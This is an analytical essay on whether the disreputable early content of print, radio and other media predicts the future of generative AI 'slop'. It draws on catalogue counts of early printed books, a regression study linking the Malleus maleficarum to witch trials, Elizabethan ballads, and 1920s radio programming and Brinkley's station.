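# What the early content of new communication media predicts about generative AI

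## The question and how to test it

Print, radio, television, the web and social media all got a bad reputation soon after they became popular, because much of their content was lurid, sexual, fraudulent or hateful. Generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request) has had a similar reception since 2022. Critics use the word "slop" for the low-quality material that people make with it in bulk, usually for advertising income or attention.

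People have long compared a new medium's bad start with those of older media. *Introduction to Media History* opens with Thomas H. Dickinson's 1923 remark in the New York Times that new media fall first to men of "vigorous imagination and ruthless temper", as the theatre, the novel and the newspaper had done before. It is much less clear what follows from the comparison. A medium's first years may predict its later ones, in which case the AI videos of 2025 are a guide to the medium in 2045, or they may predict nothing.

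Early content here means what a medium carried, and what people used it for, in roughly the first ten to fifteen years of popular use, or the first fifty for print, which spread more slowly. Sensational content is material that its makers designed to attract attention through shock, fear, sex, crime or wonder, whether or not it does harm. Harmful content injures identifiable people or raises the rate of some measurable harm. Plenty of material is sensational or harmful but not both. A ballad about a sea monster is sensational but hurts nobody, while a dull, plausible letter offering shares in a nonexistent mine can ruin its reader.

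### Three readings of early content

The optimistic reading treats early trash as a phase. Its best-known statement is in *Does the Internet Make You Smarter?* (2010), where the internet writer Clay Shirky wrote that print gave us erotic novels a century before scientific journals. When a medium makes publishing cheap, average quality drops quickly, and the institutions that restore it take much longer to build. A scientific journal needs a press and buyers, as an erotic novel does, but it also needs peer review, a set of habits that somebody first had to invent.

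The figure is less reliable than the mechanism. In a talk that same month, Shirky put the gap at 150 years. Smith (2010), in *Cognitive surplus*, a post on the BMJ's blog, then attributed a stronger claim to him, that pornography came "almost immediately" after the press and the first journal 150 years after it. The first scientific journals date from 1665, so Shirky's gaps of 100 and 150 years put the first erotic novels at about 1565 or 1515, two or three generations after Gutenberg rather than almost immediately after the press. Counts from catalogues of early printed books allow a proper test, which belongs with the history of print.

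Even if the dates were right, they would only show which kind of book came first. People kept writing erotic novels after 1665, and Shirky argues that a society cannot have the journals without the novels. The popular version of the view, that the trash comes first and then goes away, is a stronger claim than his.

Others come closer to the stronger claim. Leotta (2025), in *Spectacle, weirdness, and novelty*, compares AI video with the films of about 1895 to 1908, which the film scholar Tom Gunning named the "cinema of attractions". These films were made to astonish, with scenes such as a train arriving, two cats boxing and an elephant dying by electrocution. From the 1910s storytelling took over. Deni Ellis Béchard, in Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle*, finds a similar course in penny ballads, in the hack writers of London's Grub Street and in the roughly 8,000 five-cent cinemas running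 in the United States by 1908. In each case, on Béchard's account, producing rubbish trained writers and film-makers and built an industry that later produced good work. Snow, in *Generative AI is at Phase 3 of The Garbage Cycle*, uses the pattern to forecast that thoughtful storytellers will soon take up the tools in a fourth phase. Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, thinks AI is already leaving its first phase. In *Looking Ahead to 2026*, a post that PPC Land dates to 29 December 2025, he wrote that people were beginning to tell "spectacle" from "substance". Nadella sells AI products, so he has a commercial interest in this reading.

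On the rival reading, early content shows what a medium is for. Gerard Van Der Leun argued bluntly in Wired in 1993 that people first use a new medium to spread religious, political or sexual ideas, and that no medium succeeds commercially unless it serves "mass drives" of that kind (recorded in Elon University's database of internet predictions). If he is right, the early material reveals a permanent demand. Barss goes further in *The Erotic Engine* and credits pornography with advancing online payment and video streaming.

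The computer scientist Cal Newport drew a different lesson from early content in the autumn of 2025, after OpenAI released Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI videos. In *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, he argued that a company expecting its technology to run much of the economy would not sell advertising against fake videos of historical figures wrestling, or consider offering erotica. He took the trivial product as a sign that the technology had turned out weaker than its makers hoped. Masley, in *Slop implies capability*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same videos, arguing that a system that can photorealistically show anyone in any describable situation is plainly very capable.

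Later events favour Masley. In March 2026 OpenAI said that it would close Sora. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), the app was using a lot of scarce computing power, and the company wanted to concentrate on capital, chips and products for businesses. Newport had rightly doubted that the app could pay for itself. But OpenAI dropped it because the company had better uses for the chips, which suggests that it had not been reduced to making silly products. Anyone who judged OpenAI's purpose by Sora's feed in late 2025 would have been wrong within about six months.

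This suggests a third possibility, which gets less attention, that early content may predict little either way. *The Technology and the Society* (Williams, 1974) makes the best historical case for it. Williams, a Welsh cultural theorist, observed that manufacturers developed radio and television as systems for sending and receiving, with hardly any idea of what to send, so the means of communication "preceded their content". Early broadcasters transmitted events that were already happening, such as state occasions, sport and plays. Radio made most of its significant advances in content in the 1930s, its second decade, and television followed a similar course in the middle and late 1950s. If early programmes were whatever was available, they reflect the first broadcasters' circumstances more than the nature of broadcasting.

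Inventors were no better at foreseeing uses. The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, in *Discursos y sonidos de largo alcance*, notes that the inventors of the telephone, radio and the sound recorder thought of all three as improvements to the telegraph. Shirky, in *Newspapers and Thinking the Unthinkable*, says of early print that only hindsight showed which experiments had been turning points, which is a reason to doubt confident forecasts from a medium's first years. Early users may also just be curious. When Time's *Online Erotica* reported on a study of pornography on computer networks, the sociologist Edward Laumann suggested that the study had recorded a "gaper phenomenon", as when drivers slow down to look at a crash without wanting more crashes.

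These readings lead to different predictions. If early trash is a phase, it should dwindle as a medium ages. If it shows what the medium is for, it should remain common for decades. If it tells us little, the media with the worst beginnings should turn out no better or worse than the rest. A single case cannot support that last prediction, which is a reason to look at several media, though even six is a small number.

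### Share, volume and harm

Whether a type of content has dwindled depends on whether one measures its share or its volume. Its share is the fraction of a medium's output or use that it makes up. Its volume is the absolute amount, or the share multiplied by total output or use.

The share of disreputable content can fall while its volume rises. Suppose, hypothetically, that in a medium's fifth year people spend 100 million hours a week on it, 20% of them on some disreputable type of content. Ten years later, the total has grown to 2 billion hours a week and the share has dropped to 5%. The problem has shrunk by three quarters if measured by share, but it has grown fivefold, from 20 million hours a week to 100 million, if measured by volume. The share would have to fall below 1% for the volume to be lower than it was in the fifth year.

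People who disagree about slop are often using different measures. Snow expects people to make more garbage with AI than they ever did with YouTube, but he also expects that it will not matter because audiences will ignore it, which is a forecast about share of attention. *Generative AI is the new plastic* predicts that slop will pile up like plastic waste in the ocean, which is a forecast about volume. Both could come true. The essay *in defense of slop* offers a reason to expect both, but no measurements. It argues that when something becomes easier to make, people make far more of it, and much of the extra is poor because nobody had to think hard before making it.

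Output can also differ from use. A commenter on that essay described a YouTube channel that posted ten or more AI-made *Simpsons* recaps a day. Almost all of its videos, probably more than a thousand, did very badly, but occasionally one drew hundreds of thousands of views. A count of uploads would include every video equally, while the hours watched would come mostly from the few hits. A figure for "share" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it measures uploads or hours watched.

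Harm depends on how much damage each unit of content does as well as on volume. In the invented medium, one hour in every thousand of the disreputable content might injure somebody in the fifth year, and one in ten thousand in the fifteenth, perhaps because people have learned to be careful. Weekly injuries would then fall from 20,000 to 10,000 while the volume of that content grows fivefold. Conversely, fake investment offers might take up a thousandth of a medium's use and do more damage than all its silly videos together.

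### Four patterns and the data that would identify them

A type of content is a passing phase if both its share and its volume fall as the medium matures. To show this, a historian needs counts of that content and of the medium's total output or use, made using the same definitions over several decades. Early cinema may be an example, but Leotta's evidence shows only which form dominated, not how many films of each kind were made. The film industry grew so much after 1908 that studios may well have made more films built on spectacle than before, even as the share of such films shrank.

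If a trait is lasting, the content keeps a stable share for decades, which comparable samples from widely separated years would show. Mumbrella's *Dismiss AI slop at your peril* gives a possible example in CNN, the first 24-hour news channel, which critics mocked as "Chicken Noodle News" after its launch in 1980. The article argues that the critics were partly right, because round-the-clock news caused a lasting shift in journalism from careful checking towards speed. This is a commentator's judgement and can't replace a count, but it describes the kind of lasting change in question.

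Displacement means that content leaves a medium's main outlets and continues in other outlets or across a border. It is easy to mistake for a passing phase, because figures from the main outlets look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers need figures from the places where the content might have gone, and some sign that it rose there when it fell in the main outlets.

In the delayed harm pattern, a medium's worst harm comes long after its early years. Testing for it requires a long record of the harm itself, such as deaths, prosecutions or money lost, and a comparison between people the medium reached and similar people it did not. Without the comparison, a war or a slump could explain a rise in harm. A study that covers only a medium's first decade cannot rule this pattern out.

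The patterns can overlap, as when content moves to a less supervised outlet and causes the most harm there years later. They also don't cover every case. In the invented medium, the content's share falls while its volume rises, which is neither a passing phase nor a lasting trait, so an accurate description has to give both the share and the volume.

### Starting dates

Each medium needs a starting date, and the useful one is the beginning of popular use. Invention often came much earlier.

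| Medium | Starting date | Reason for the choice | End of the early period |
|---|---|---|---|
| European print | about 1450 | Gutenberg begins printing with movable type in Mainz | about 1500 |
| Broadcast radio | 1920 | Regular broadcasts to the general public begin in the United States | 1930–35 |
| US television | about 1947 | Stations and sets begin to multiply after the war | 1957–62 |
| The web | 1993 | Mosaic, an easy graphical browser, opens the web to non-specialists | 2003–08 |
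| Social media | about 2003 | MySpace launches, with Facebook a year behind | 2013–18 |
| Generative AI | 2022, with forerunners from 2017 | Image generators and ChatGPT reach a mass public | 2032–37 |

Several of these dates are open to argument. Williams treats 1923 and 1924 as the decisive years for radio, because manufacturers then worked out how to make a small, simple home receiver. American television had a public service in 1939, but sets were very expensive and the war stopped its growth.

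The choice of starting date matters more for the web. Before 1993, people were already using bulletin boards, computers they dialled in to by telephone. Gizmodo describes boards with names like "Sexy Modem" and "Cyberlust", as well as erotic games on CD-ROM. A history that starts in 1993 leaves these out and so makes early online life look a little more respectable than it was.

In 2017, internet users began circulating face-swapped sexual videos under the name deepfakes, a term that now covers any realistic AI-made image, video or recording of a real person. Simon's *Beyond Slop* traces image generators back further, from the psychedelic dogs of Deep Dream through StyleGAN's invented faces to the photorealistic pictures of today's diffusion models. Counting from 2022, generative AI at the end of 2026 is four years into its early period. The other five media have finished theirs, so any comparison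 is between an incomplete case and complete ones.

### Biases in the historical record

The early content that survives is a biased sample of what was produced, because cheap print was lost most often. Béchard notes that ballads sold for pennies and that people tacked them to alehouse walls, where paper does not last well. Libraries kept the large bound volumes. A count of surviving books therefore understates the cheap and sensational part of early printing. Shirky writes that throwaway material "gets thrown away". A later observer then compares the few good things left from the past with everything in the present, and can conclude that an earlier medium outgrew its trash even if it never did.

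Memory biases the record in the other direction, because people retell scandals and forget dull programmes. According to Digital Trends, Barss, whose book is about pornography driving technology, debunked the familiar story that VHS beat Betamax because Sony kept pornography off Betamax. Sony's policy covered only material that Sony itself produced, and plenty of pornography was available on Betamax. Police records are skewed in a similar way. American Heritage's *When Sex Drives Technological Innovation* mentions the seizure of 130,000 erotic photographs in London in 1874. That figure is a useful minimum for the number of erotic photographs, but it doesn't show their share of all photographs, because the police didn't count ordinary ones such as family portraits.

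Critics' complaints about a new medium often survive better than the content they criticized. Shirky quotes Martin Luther calling the multitude of books a great evil, and Edgar Allan Poe saying much the same three centuries later. Both objected to the number of books, and neither indicated what share of them was bad. Such alarm is sometimes justified and sometimes a moral panic, meaning public alarm about a supposed threat that is out of proportion to the evidence. Deciding which it is requires separate evidence about the content.

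The meaning of "sensational" also changes. According to *Law in the Electronic Brothel*, the fifteenth-century Church regulated sexual material in print only when it was mixed with politically dangerous messages, but began to worry about print corrupting morals within the following century. A historian who relied on the Church's prohibitions might mistake this change in the censors' views for a surge in obscenity. The meaning of "slop" is no more stable. Kommers and colleagues define it by superficial competence, little effort and ease of mass production. In *The term "AI slop" is sloppy*, Belshaw objects that all of these criteria shift as technology makes it easier to produce things that look good. A count of slop made in 2025 may therefore mean nothing to someone trying to repeat it in 2035, whereas a count of nude photographs or fake investment offers can be repeated fifty years later.

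## Print, 1450 to 1700

Europe's first printers worked mainly for churches, lawyers and schools. Dondi (2020), in *The 15cBOOKTRADE Project and the Study of Incunabula as Historical Sources*, counts about 28,500 surviving editions from before 1501 (an edition is all the copies made from one setting of type). Dondi's team at Oxford assigned each a main subject. Theology leads with 4,928 editions, followed by law with 4,480. Grammar, much of it Latin for schoolchildren, is fourth with 2,516. Together these three subjects make up 42% of the total. About 70% of the catalogued editions are in Latin, which most Europeans could not read.

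Many of the texts were old. According to Leu, a historian at Zurich's Zentralbibliothek, just 38 authors or titles account for nearly 30% of everything printed in the period, and most of those authors had died before Gutenberg was born. Printers returned to Cicero, Donatus's grammar and Thomas Aquinas because they knew these would sell. They also took risks on newer works. Dondi found 11,865 editions of works written after 1450, almost as many as the 12,518 editions of medieval works. Shirky wrote that the press brought a flood of contemporary literature, most of it mediocre. Dondi's counts confirm the flood but don't measure the quality of the works.

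Hardly anyone could afford these books. A journeyman earned about one guilder a month, Leu reports, and the Nuremberg Bible of 1485 cost six. A broader public could not afford even single printed sheets until the 1520s. Falk Eisermann, who heads the Berlin State Library's catalogue of fifteenth-century printing, has also rejected the common view that the single sheets of that century were an early mass medium (*Speaker details early print media*, The Dartmouth, 2010). Print's first fifty years are therefore a poor test of theories about popular media, because clergy and lawyers bought most of the books and printers supplied what they wanted. From the 1520s, the most-read authors were Luther, Melanchthon and Erasmus, with the Bible alongside them. These works were not trash either, but a ranking of authors leaves out anonymous ballads.

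### How much has disappeared

All these counts rest on surviving copies. In Bruni and Pettegree's *Lost Books* (2016), a collection of studies, Jonathan Green and Frank McIntyre estimate how many editions have vanished. They borrow a method that biologists use to estimate how many butterfly species a survey has missed, treating editions as species and surviving copies as specimens. If many editions survive in only one copy, many more probably survive in none. Green and McIntyre count the editions known from one copy, from two, from three and so on, fit a statistical curve (a negative binomial distribution) to those counts, and extend it back to zero copies.

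The answer depends on whether one curve is meant to fit every kind of book. In the table, a folio is a large book made of sheets folded once, a quarto is made of sheets folded twice, an octavo is made of sheets folded three times, and a broadside is a single unfolded sheet.

| Format | Surviving editions | Known from one copy only | Estimated loss, all formats fitted together | Estimated loss, each format fitted separately |
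|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folio | 7,927 | 6% | 15% | 8% |
| Quarto | 13,312 | 23% | 29% | 50% |
| Octavo | 5,092 | 45% | 40% | 91% |
| Broadside | 2,356 | 60% | 60% | no usable estimate |
| All | 28,687 | 24% | 31% | 62%, without broadsides |

By either method, small, cheap items disappeared far more often than large ones. The business records of the time are less consistent. Eisermann's chapter in *Lost Books* describes the account book of a press in a Florentine nunnery, San Jacopo di Ripoli, for 1476 to 1484. About half of what the press printed is lost, and for 1477 five editions survive and thirteen do not. Its business was largely broadsides and other ephemera. Yet scholars have failed to identify only 5 to 10% of the books that German printers advertised in the same decades. The most likely explanation is that printers advertised books but not sheets.

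The surviving record can't rule out that a fairly large share of fifteenth-century editions were sensational. University of Oxford's *What was printed in the 15th century?* mentions a substantial amount of printing about current affairs, for the needs of everyday life, that has almost entirely gone. If every lost edition was sensational, those editions alone would bring the sensational share to about a third of all editions on the lower estimate of losses and well over half on the higher one. Neither figure is credible, because schoolbooks and prayers also wore out with use. A share of editions also overstates the importance of single sheets. At equal print runs, the 3,594 broadsides that Green and McIntyre think are lost would have used about as much paper as seven books of 500 sheets each. Even counting the sheets that are now lost, fifteenth-century presses used nearly all their paper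 for respectable material.

### Erotic books and the first scientific journals

The catalogues also allow a test of Shirky's claim that erotic novels preceded scientific journals by a century. A good candidate for the first erotic novel is a story of adultery that Enea Silvio Piccolomini, later Pope Pius II, wrote in 1444, before he took holy orders. The Éditions Lyonnaises de Romans' *ELR 27* (2024) dates its first printing, at Cologne, to between about 1467 and 1470. The Metropolitan Museum of Art's *Storia di due amanti (Tale of Two Lovers)* describes the story as tragic and rather cynical, although the Italian version has a happy ending. Quaritch, a bookseller offering a copy, calls it full of erotic imagery and a bestseller of its century. It predates the more obvious candidate, the *Hypnerotomachia Poliphili*, which the Venetian printer Aldus Manutius issued in 1499. That book, probably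 by the Dominican friar Francesco Colonna, is an illustrated story of a lover's dream within a dream.

| Date | Publication | Years before the first scientific journals |
|---|---|---|
| about 1468 | Piccolomini's *Tale of Two Lovers* | 197 |
| 1499 | *Hypnerotomachia Poliphili* | 166 |
| 1534 | First of Pietro Aretino's dialogues, in which a courtesan compares the lives of nuns, wives and whores | 131 |
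| 1665 | *Journal des sçavans* in Paris and *Philosophical Transactions* in London | 0 |

Shirky had the order right, and the gap was, if anything, longer than a century. His other figure, 150 years, falls between the gaps measured from the *Hypnerotomachia* and from Aretino. The claim that pornography arrived "almost immediately" after the press is also more plausible than it seemed, but only if pornography is defined broadly enough to include Piccolomini's story.

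The gap between early printed erotica and the first scientific journal does not show that a new medium begins with erotica, although some people cite Shirky for that claim. Piccolomini's tale had circulated in manuscript for over twenty years, so its Cologne printer only had to set it in type, whereas the scientific journal, as Shirky argued, was a new institution. Books of natural science reached print at about the same time as erotica. Johannes von Speyer, the first printer in Venice, published Pliny's encyclopaedia of the natural world in 1469, within a year or two of the *Tale*, and a Venetian press finished a five-volume Aristotle in 1498, the year before the *Hypnerotomachia*. The journal, which came two centuries later, was a better way of organising the science.

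Erotic fiction was also rare. IntraText's *Eneas Silvius Piccolomini* lists 31 editions of the *Tale* in the British Museum's catalogue, dated from 1468 to 1566. Even if all 31 had appeared before 1501, they would make up only about 0.1% of the surviving editions from that period. Other editions have certainly been lost. The Incunabula Short Title Catalogue's *De duobus amantibus Euryalo et Lucretia* records a Low German translation of 1478 that survives in two libraries, one of which has only four leaves. Multiplying the count by ten to allow for such losses would still put erotic fiction at around 1%, compared with 17% for theology.

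### A handbook for witch-hunters

A much more harmful book was the *Malleus maleficarum* ("Hammer of Evil-Doers"), a legal manual in Latin that Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican inquisitor, published at Speyer in 1487. Europeans had believed in harmful magic for centuries, and courts had occasionally tried people for it. Kramer told secular judges that witches belonged to an organised conspiracy with the devil. He advised that judges could use torture, hearsay and indefinite detention against such an enemy, though the law ordinarily forbade them. Between 1450 and 1750 European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about 45,000 of them.

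*Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe* (Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao, 2024) is the best quantitative test of whether printing helped to cause the witch trials. It covers 553 towns and cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire, each with at least 2,000 inhabitants, from 1400 to 1650. For each year, the data show whether a city held its first witch trial. Cities leave the data after their first trial because the study is about what made them start. About a quarter of the cities ever held a trial. There were roughly 140 first trials in 125,163 city-years, so an average city had about one chance in 900 of starting in any given year.

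The study measures the influence of the *Malleus* in two ways, both based on the 28 editions printed in nine cities. The simpler measure is the number of editions printed anywhere in the previous ten years, which averages 1.09 with a standard deviation of 1.73. The second divides each of those editions by the square root of the distance between the city where it was printed and the city in question, so that nearer editions count for more.

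A logistic regression then estimates how each factor changes the odds of a first trial, which are the probability that one happens divided by the probability that it does not. The regression works with the logarithm of these odds. The other factors include earlier trials, each city's place in the trade network, battles between Catholics and Protestants, temperature and rainfall, and how each city was governed. Because the regression is Bayesian, it yields a range of plausible values for each coefficient, and the published ranges each contain 89% of the probability.

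The coefficient for recent editions is 0.26, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.55. One standard deviation more recent editions is therefore associated with about 30% higher odds of a first trial, with an interval from a negligible 3% to a large 73%. For an average city, a 30% increase would raise the yearly chance from about one in 900 to one in 700. Doten-Snitker and colleagues call the association modest. They suspect that better data would strengthen it, since they know where and when printers issued each edition but not the number of copies or where they went.

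The evidence suggests that cities closer in time to the book's publication were more likely to begin trials, but it doesn't show the same for cities closer in space, although the paper's summary claims both. In the measure that accounts for distance, the coefficient for nearby editions is -0.13, with an interval from -0.46 to 0.07, so there is no clear relation with distance, and the central estimate has the wrong sign. The paper acknowledges this in the sentence after the claim. It attributes the result to books travelling well and reading the same everywhere, and to straight-line distance being a crude guide to where copies went.

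That explanation is reasonable, but the finding then depends entirely on timing, because the number of recent editions in any one year is the same for all 553 cities. The regression shows that first trials were more common after a decade in which printers had issued the *Malleus* often. Anything else that rose and fell in the same decades could produce that pattern. The model controls for battles, weather and trials elsewhere, but it has no separate term for the period. Trials in neighbouring cities are a much stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 1.23 and an interval from 0.93 to 1.54, which suggests that magistrates learned more from nearby trials than from the *Malleus*.

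The causation may also have run the other way, with printers issuing the book because people already wanted trials. Doten-Snitker and colleagues reply that only five of the nine cities that printed it held trials, and that three of those five held none after 1489. If local demand had driven the printing, more of the printing cities should have been hunting witches. This reply isn't convincing, because printers did not depend on local demand. Dondi stresses that no printing town could absorb a whole edition, and finds that of 1,387 fifteenth-century Venetian books now in Oxford's Bodleian Library, early owners used 19% in Germany and 13% in Britain. A printer in a town without witch trials could have been supplying judges 300 miles away. Doten-Snitker and colleagues themselves explain that distance did not matter because books travelled, so they can't also assume that printers sold mainly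 to their neighbours.

A rival explanation is that Catholic and Protestant churches competed for followers by showing their zeal against witches. The economists Peter Leeson and Jacob Russ reach this conclusion in *Witch Trials* (2017), using data on more than 43,000 people tried in 21 countries. Doten-Snitker and colleagues find some support for it, since the odds of a city's first trial were higher when there had been more battles between Catholics and Protestants anywhere in the previous decade. But the odds were lower when battles took place close to the city, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the theory. Competition between churches and a printed manual could both have contributed. Neither study isolates the effect of print as an experiment would.

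Nuremberg's councillors consulted the book in 1489 when weighing charges against residents, and officials in Trier explicitly used it to justify trials in the early 1580s. In each city that printed it, the book made up only 0.003% to 0.39% of all titles up to 1650.

The harm also came late. Kramer's first edition and thirteen more appeared by 1520, but the next did not appear for over fifty years. Printers then issued another fifteen between 1574 and 1620. (That makes 29, one more than the number in the regression.) In 1560, a historian of print could reasonably have called the book a passing phase, since there had been no new edition for four decades. The mass trials came later, reaching Wiesensteig in 1562, Trier in 1581, Würzburg in 1625 to 1631 and Bamberg in 1627 to 1632. Würzburg's began about 175 years after Gutenberg's press and 138 years after the *Malleus* first went on sale. Wiesensteig's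 began before the second run of editions, so the reprints cannot have started the revival, although they may have spread it.

An essay from Religion News Service likens all this to a viral conspiracy theory. The comparison fits the content, but the idea spread more slowly. When Doten-Snitker and colleagues tried five-year and twenty-year windows instead of ten, they found no immediate relation between the book and new trials. They describe an idea that spread gradually as readers absorbed it and officials watched their neighbours. It also entered institutions. Charles V's imperial law code of 1532 made harmful witchcraft a capital crime, and by the later sixteenth century rulers could hire specialists who offered to run a witch-hunt for them. The regression covers effects over twenty years at most, so it does not measure this longer process. It is plausible that the edition of 1487 contributed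 to deaths in the 1620s, but this is an inference from the chronology and from documents such as Trier's, and wars, religious conflict and weak courts also contributed to those deaths.

### Murders, monsters and ballads

Sensational news became popular once people could afford it, and some serious authors wrote it. Sebastian Brant, a law professor at Basel, published a sheet on the conjoined twins born near Worms in 1495 and read them as a sign about the Empire. In 1523 Luther and Melanchthon issued a pamphlet on two monsters, a deformed calf from Saxony and a creature with an ass's head that had supposedly washed up in Rome, and said God had sent them to condemn monks and the pope. Although Luther complained about the multitude of books, he was adding the kind of work a modern critic would object to. Leu reproduces a later example, Georg Kreydlein's 1561 pamphlet on the northern lights over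 Nuremberg, which Kreydlein also took for a sign from God.

From 1557, London's printers entered titles in a register kept by their guild, the Stationers' Company, to secure the right to publish them. The register includes works of which no copy survives. In a chapter of *Lost Books*, Alexandra Hill sorts the entries from the 1590s by type and checks which titles still exist. Religion made up 25% of entries, fiction 23%, ballads 15% and news 11%. Among the surviving works, religion's share rises to 35% and the ballads' share falls to roughly zero, because only two of the almost 200 ballads registered that decade survive.

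A ballad was a song printed on a single sheet, often with a woodcut. When Thomas Merry murdered Robert Beech in 1594, printers registered five ballads about it between 29 August and 9 September, two on the crime and three on the execution, following the story as it developed much as newspapers later would. Most ballads were not about murder. The lost titles include a quarrel between husband and wife over the breeches, a lament on the price of corn and a tribute to a performing horse called Morocco. News was mostly sober too, though it included an account of a "wretched witche" in Huntingdonshire. Over a third of it concerned the religious wars in France, and registrations dropped sharply when the fighting died down. Ballads and news together made up 26% of entries in the register, so lurid material was probably well below a quarter. This upper limit is rough because some of the fiction was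 also lurid and printers did not register everything.

Nothing in these figures suggests that print began with rubbish and later improved. The sensational share may well have risen between 1500 and 1600, as print became cheaper, but the evidence is suggestive at best, because Dondi's subjects do not match Hill's categories and a register of titles is not a count of editions.

Broadsides about murders were still selling two and a half centuries later. Henry Mayhew, a journalist who interviewed London's street traders around 1850, collected sales figures for those about famous murderers. He gives 2.5 million copies for James Rush and another 2.5 million for Frederick and Maria Manning, all hanged in 1849. England and Wales then had about 18 million inhabitants, so the Manning figure amounts to one sheet for every seven people. The figures come from the trade and may be exaggerated, but even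 a tenth of 2.5 million would be far more than any Elizabethan sheet sold. Leu gives 1,300 copies as the usual edition size in the sixteenth century, and at that size the five ballads on Beech's murder would have totalled 6,500 copies.

The broadside died out, but its crime stories moved into newspapers. Parliament abolished the newspaper stamp duty in 1855, which made cheap papers possible, and ended public hangings in 1868, which took away the crowds that had bought last dying speeches. The *Illustrated Police News*, founded in 1864, printed much the same mixture of crime and woodcuts every week, so anyone counting only broadsides would mistake this move for a decline.

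Sensational crime and wonder stories never left print, and their volume grew enormously, so they were not a passing phase. It is harder to decide whether they count as a lasting trait. Total printing also grew enormously, and their share of it could have risen or fallen, since nobody has counted them in the same way for 1590 and 1850.

### What censors suppressed

Governments and churches tried to control print throughout this period, which complicates any claim about how it developed naturally. The best-known attempt is the Index of Prohibited Books that Pope Paul IV issued in 1559. It banned everything by Aretino, Machiavelli and Erasmus, who was one of the most widely read authors of the century. Its main targets were heresy and insults to the Church. The Index also prohibited Boccaccio's *Decameron*, but in 1573 a team of Florentine scholars produced an approved version that turned many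 of the lecherous monks and nuns into lay people and kept much of the lechery.

In 1584 the London printer John Wolfe published Aretino's dialogues in Italian under a false place of publication. Wolfe also did respectable work, and seven years later he was registering news from the English army in France. The ban on the dialogues probably made them harder to buy in Italy, but it also gave a Protestant printer a reason to supply them. This is a case of displacement across a border in which the new outlet is known.

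The *Malleus* did not need such a disguise. Kramer printed it with a papal bull against witches and an endorsement from Cologne's theologians, and later editions often kept both. The second run of editions began in 1574, fifteen years after the Index. A gatekeeper is anyone able to stop content before it reaches an audience, and the Church was the most powerful one in Europe. Its officials largely agreed with the *Malleus*, so they let through the book that probably did the most damage. Some Church authorities disagreed and had obstructed Kramer's earlier witch hunts. He wrote the book partly to answer them, but they had no means of stopping a book that appeared to have the pope's approval.

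English censorship had similar priorities. Official licensers had to approve books before publication, and the guild's monopoly made the rule easier to enforce. Hill notes that printers in the 1590s mostly avoided domestic politics for fear of the consequences, but they registered works about murders, witches and marital fights without trouble. When the system broke down in 1641, on the eve of the civil war, the number of titles printed annually more than doubled. Much of the increase was political and religious argument, the clearest sign of what licensing had been holding back. Parliament restored licensing in 1643 and passed a new Licensing Act in 1662, after the monarchy's return.

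That Act lapsed for good in 1695, when the Commons declined to renew it, chiefly because of complaints about monopoly, delay and arbitrary searches. London had its first daily newspaper by 1702. There was no great surge in erotica, since a fair amount had already been on sale under licensing. The secular courts were also slow to act against it. When the Crown prosecuted James Read in 1708 for printing a book of bawdy verse called *The Fifteen Plagues of a Maidenhead*, the judges dismissed the case, holding that obscene writing was a matter for the Church courts.

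## Radio from the 1920s

Radio reached ordinary homes much faster than print had. Almost no American family owned a receiver in 1920, but about 40% did by 1930 and about 80% by 1940. Clergy, lawyers and schools bought most of the first printed books, whereas the early radio audience included farmers, shopkeepers and children. Early radio is therefore better evidence than early print of what a new medium carries when its audience is the general public.

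### What New York stations broadcast in 1927

In 1928 the sociologist George Lundberg published the most useful early count of radio programming, which Lichty and Topping (1975) reprint in *American Broadcasting*. He sorted all the programmes that New York City's 19 stations broadcast in February 1927 by subject and added up the time for each. The programmes totalled 2,835 hours, or a little over five hours per station per day.

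| Subject | Hours | Share of airtime |
|---|---|---|
| Music other than dance music | 1,362 | 48.0% |
| Dance music | 744 | 26.2% |
| Educational talks, lectures and travelogues | 264 | 9.3% |
| Religion | 150 | 5.3% |
| News, market prices, weather and police alarms | 81 | 2.8% |
| Drama and readings | 75 | 2.6% |
| Miscellaneous | 76 | 2.6% |
| Sport | 50 | 1.8% |
| Children's programmes | 33 | 1.1% |

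Politics, which Lundberg put under miscellaneous, took up about 0.2% of airtime, or less than six hours in total across all 19 stations that month.

Advertising is not listed separately because stations mixed it into everything else. Announcers read out sponsors' names and gave short sales talks between programme items. Lundberg nevertheless concluded that radio served almost entirely as entertainment meant to advertise radio itself and the businesses that provided the programmes. He thought it had very little direct influence on public opinion.

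Very little of this programming could have been sensational. Talks, plays, news and miscellaneous programmes together filled about 17% of the airtime, and the sensational share must have been far lower. The count fits Williams's observation that early broadcasters transmitted whatever already existed, which in New York included plenty of orchestras.

But Lundberg classified programmes by subject, not quality, so a quack doctor's health talk would have counted as educational. New York was also not typical. In the winter of 1925–26, the magazine Radio Broadcast reported one listener's complaint that many smaller stations put on cheap vaudeville acts whose patter was "often offensive and sometimes obscene". A count of New York's stations would miss much of such material.

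The schedules of 1927 were a poor guide to those of the next decade, though a forecaster with Lundberg's table would have been right that music would last. In 1925 H. V. Kaltenborn, a newspaper editor who had become one of the first radio news commentators, wrote that radio was unsuitable for direct advertising and that its great future lay in education. By 1938 the makers of Jell-O were spending about $25,000 a week to keep the comedian Jack Benny on the air, and two magazine writers wrote that what counted in radio was its ability to sell. The national networks had no dramatic programmes before the 1927–28 season, when they had five. Crime series such as *Gang Busters* had also arrived by 1938, so one kind of sensational content became common only after radio's first decade.

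### John Brinkley's numbered medicines

John R. Brinkley, the most notorious early broadcaster, ran a hospital in Milford, Kansas, where from about 1918 he implanted pieces of goat testicle in men who hoped to recover their virility. The operation had no medical value and usually cost $750. In September 1923 his hospital association obtained a licence for a radio station, KFKB, when the Secretary of Commerce had little power to refuse one.

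The station's business is unusually well documented because it ended up in court. According to the appeal ruling, *KFKB Broadcasting Ass'n v. Federal Radio Commission* (Robb, 1931), Brinkley spoke for three half-hours a day in a programme called the "medical question box". Listeners wrote in with their symptoms and signed with a code name. Brinkley, who had never met them, read out the letters, named an illness and prescribed medicines that the public knew only by number. Druggists in an association he had formed sold these medicines and paid a fee on each sale of certain ones, and the money went to the station.

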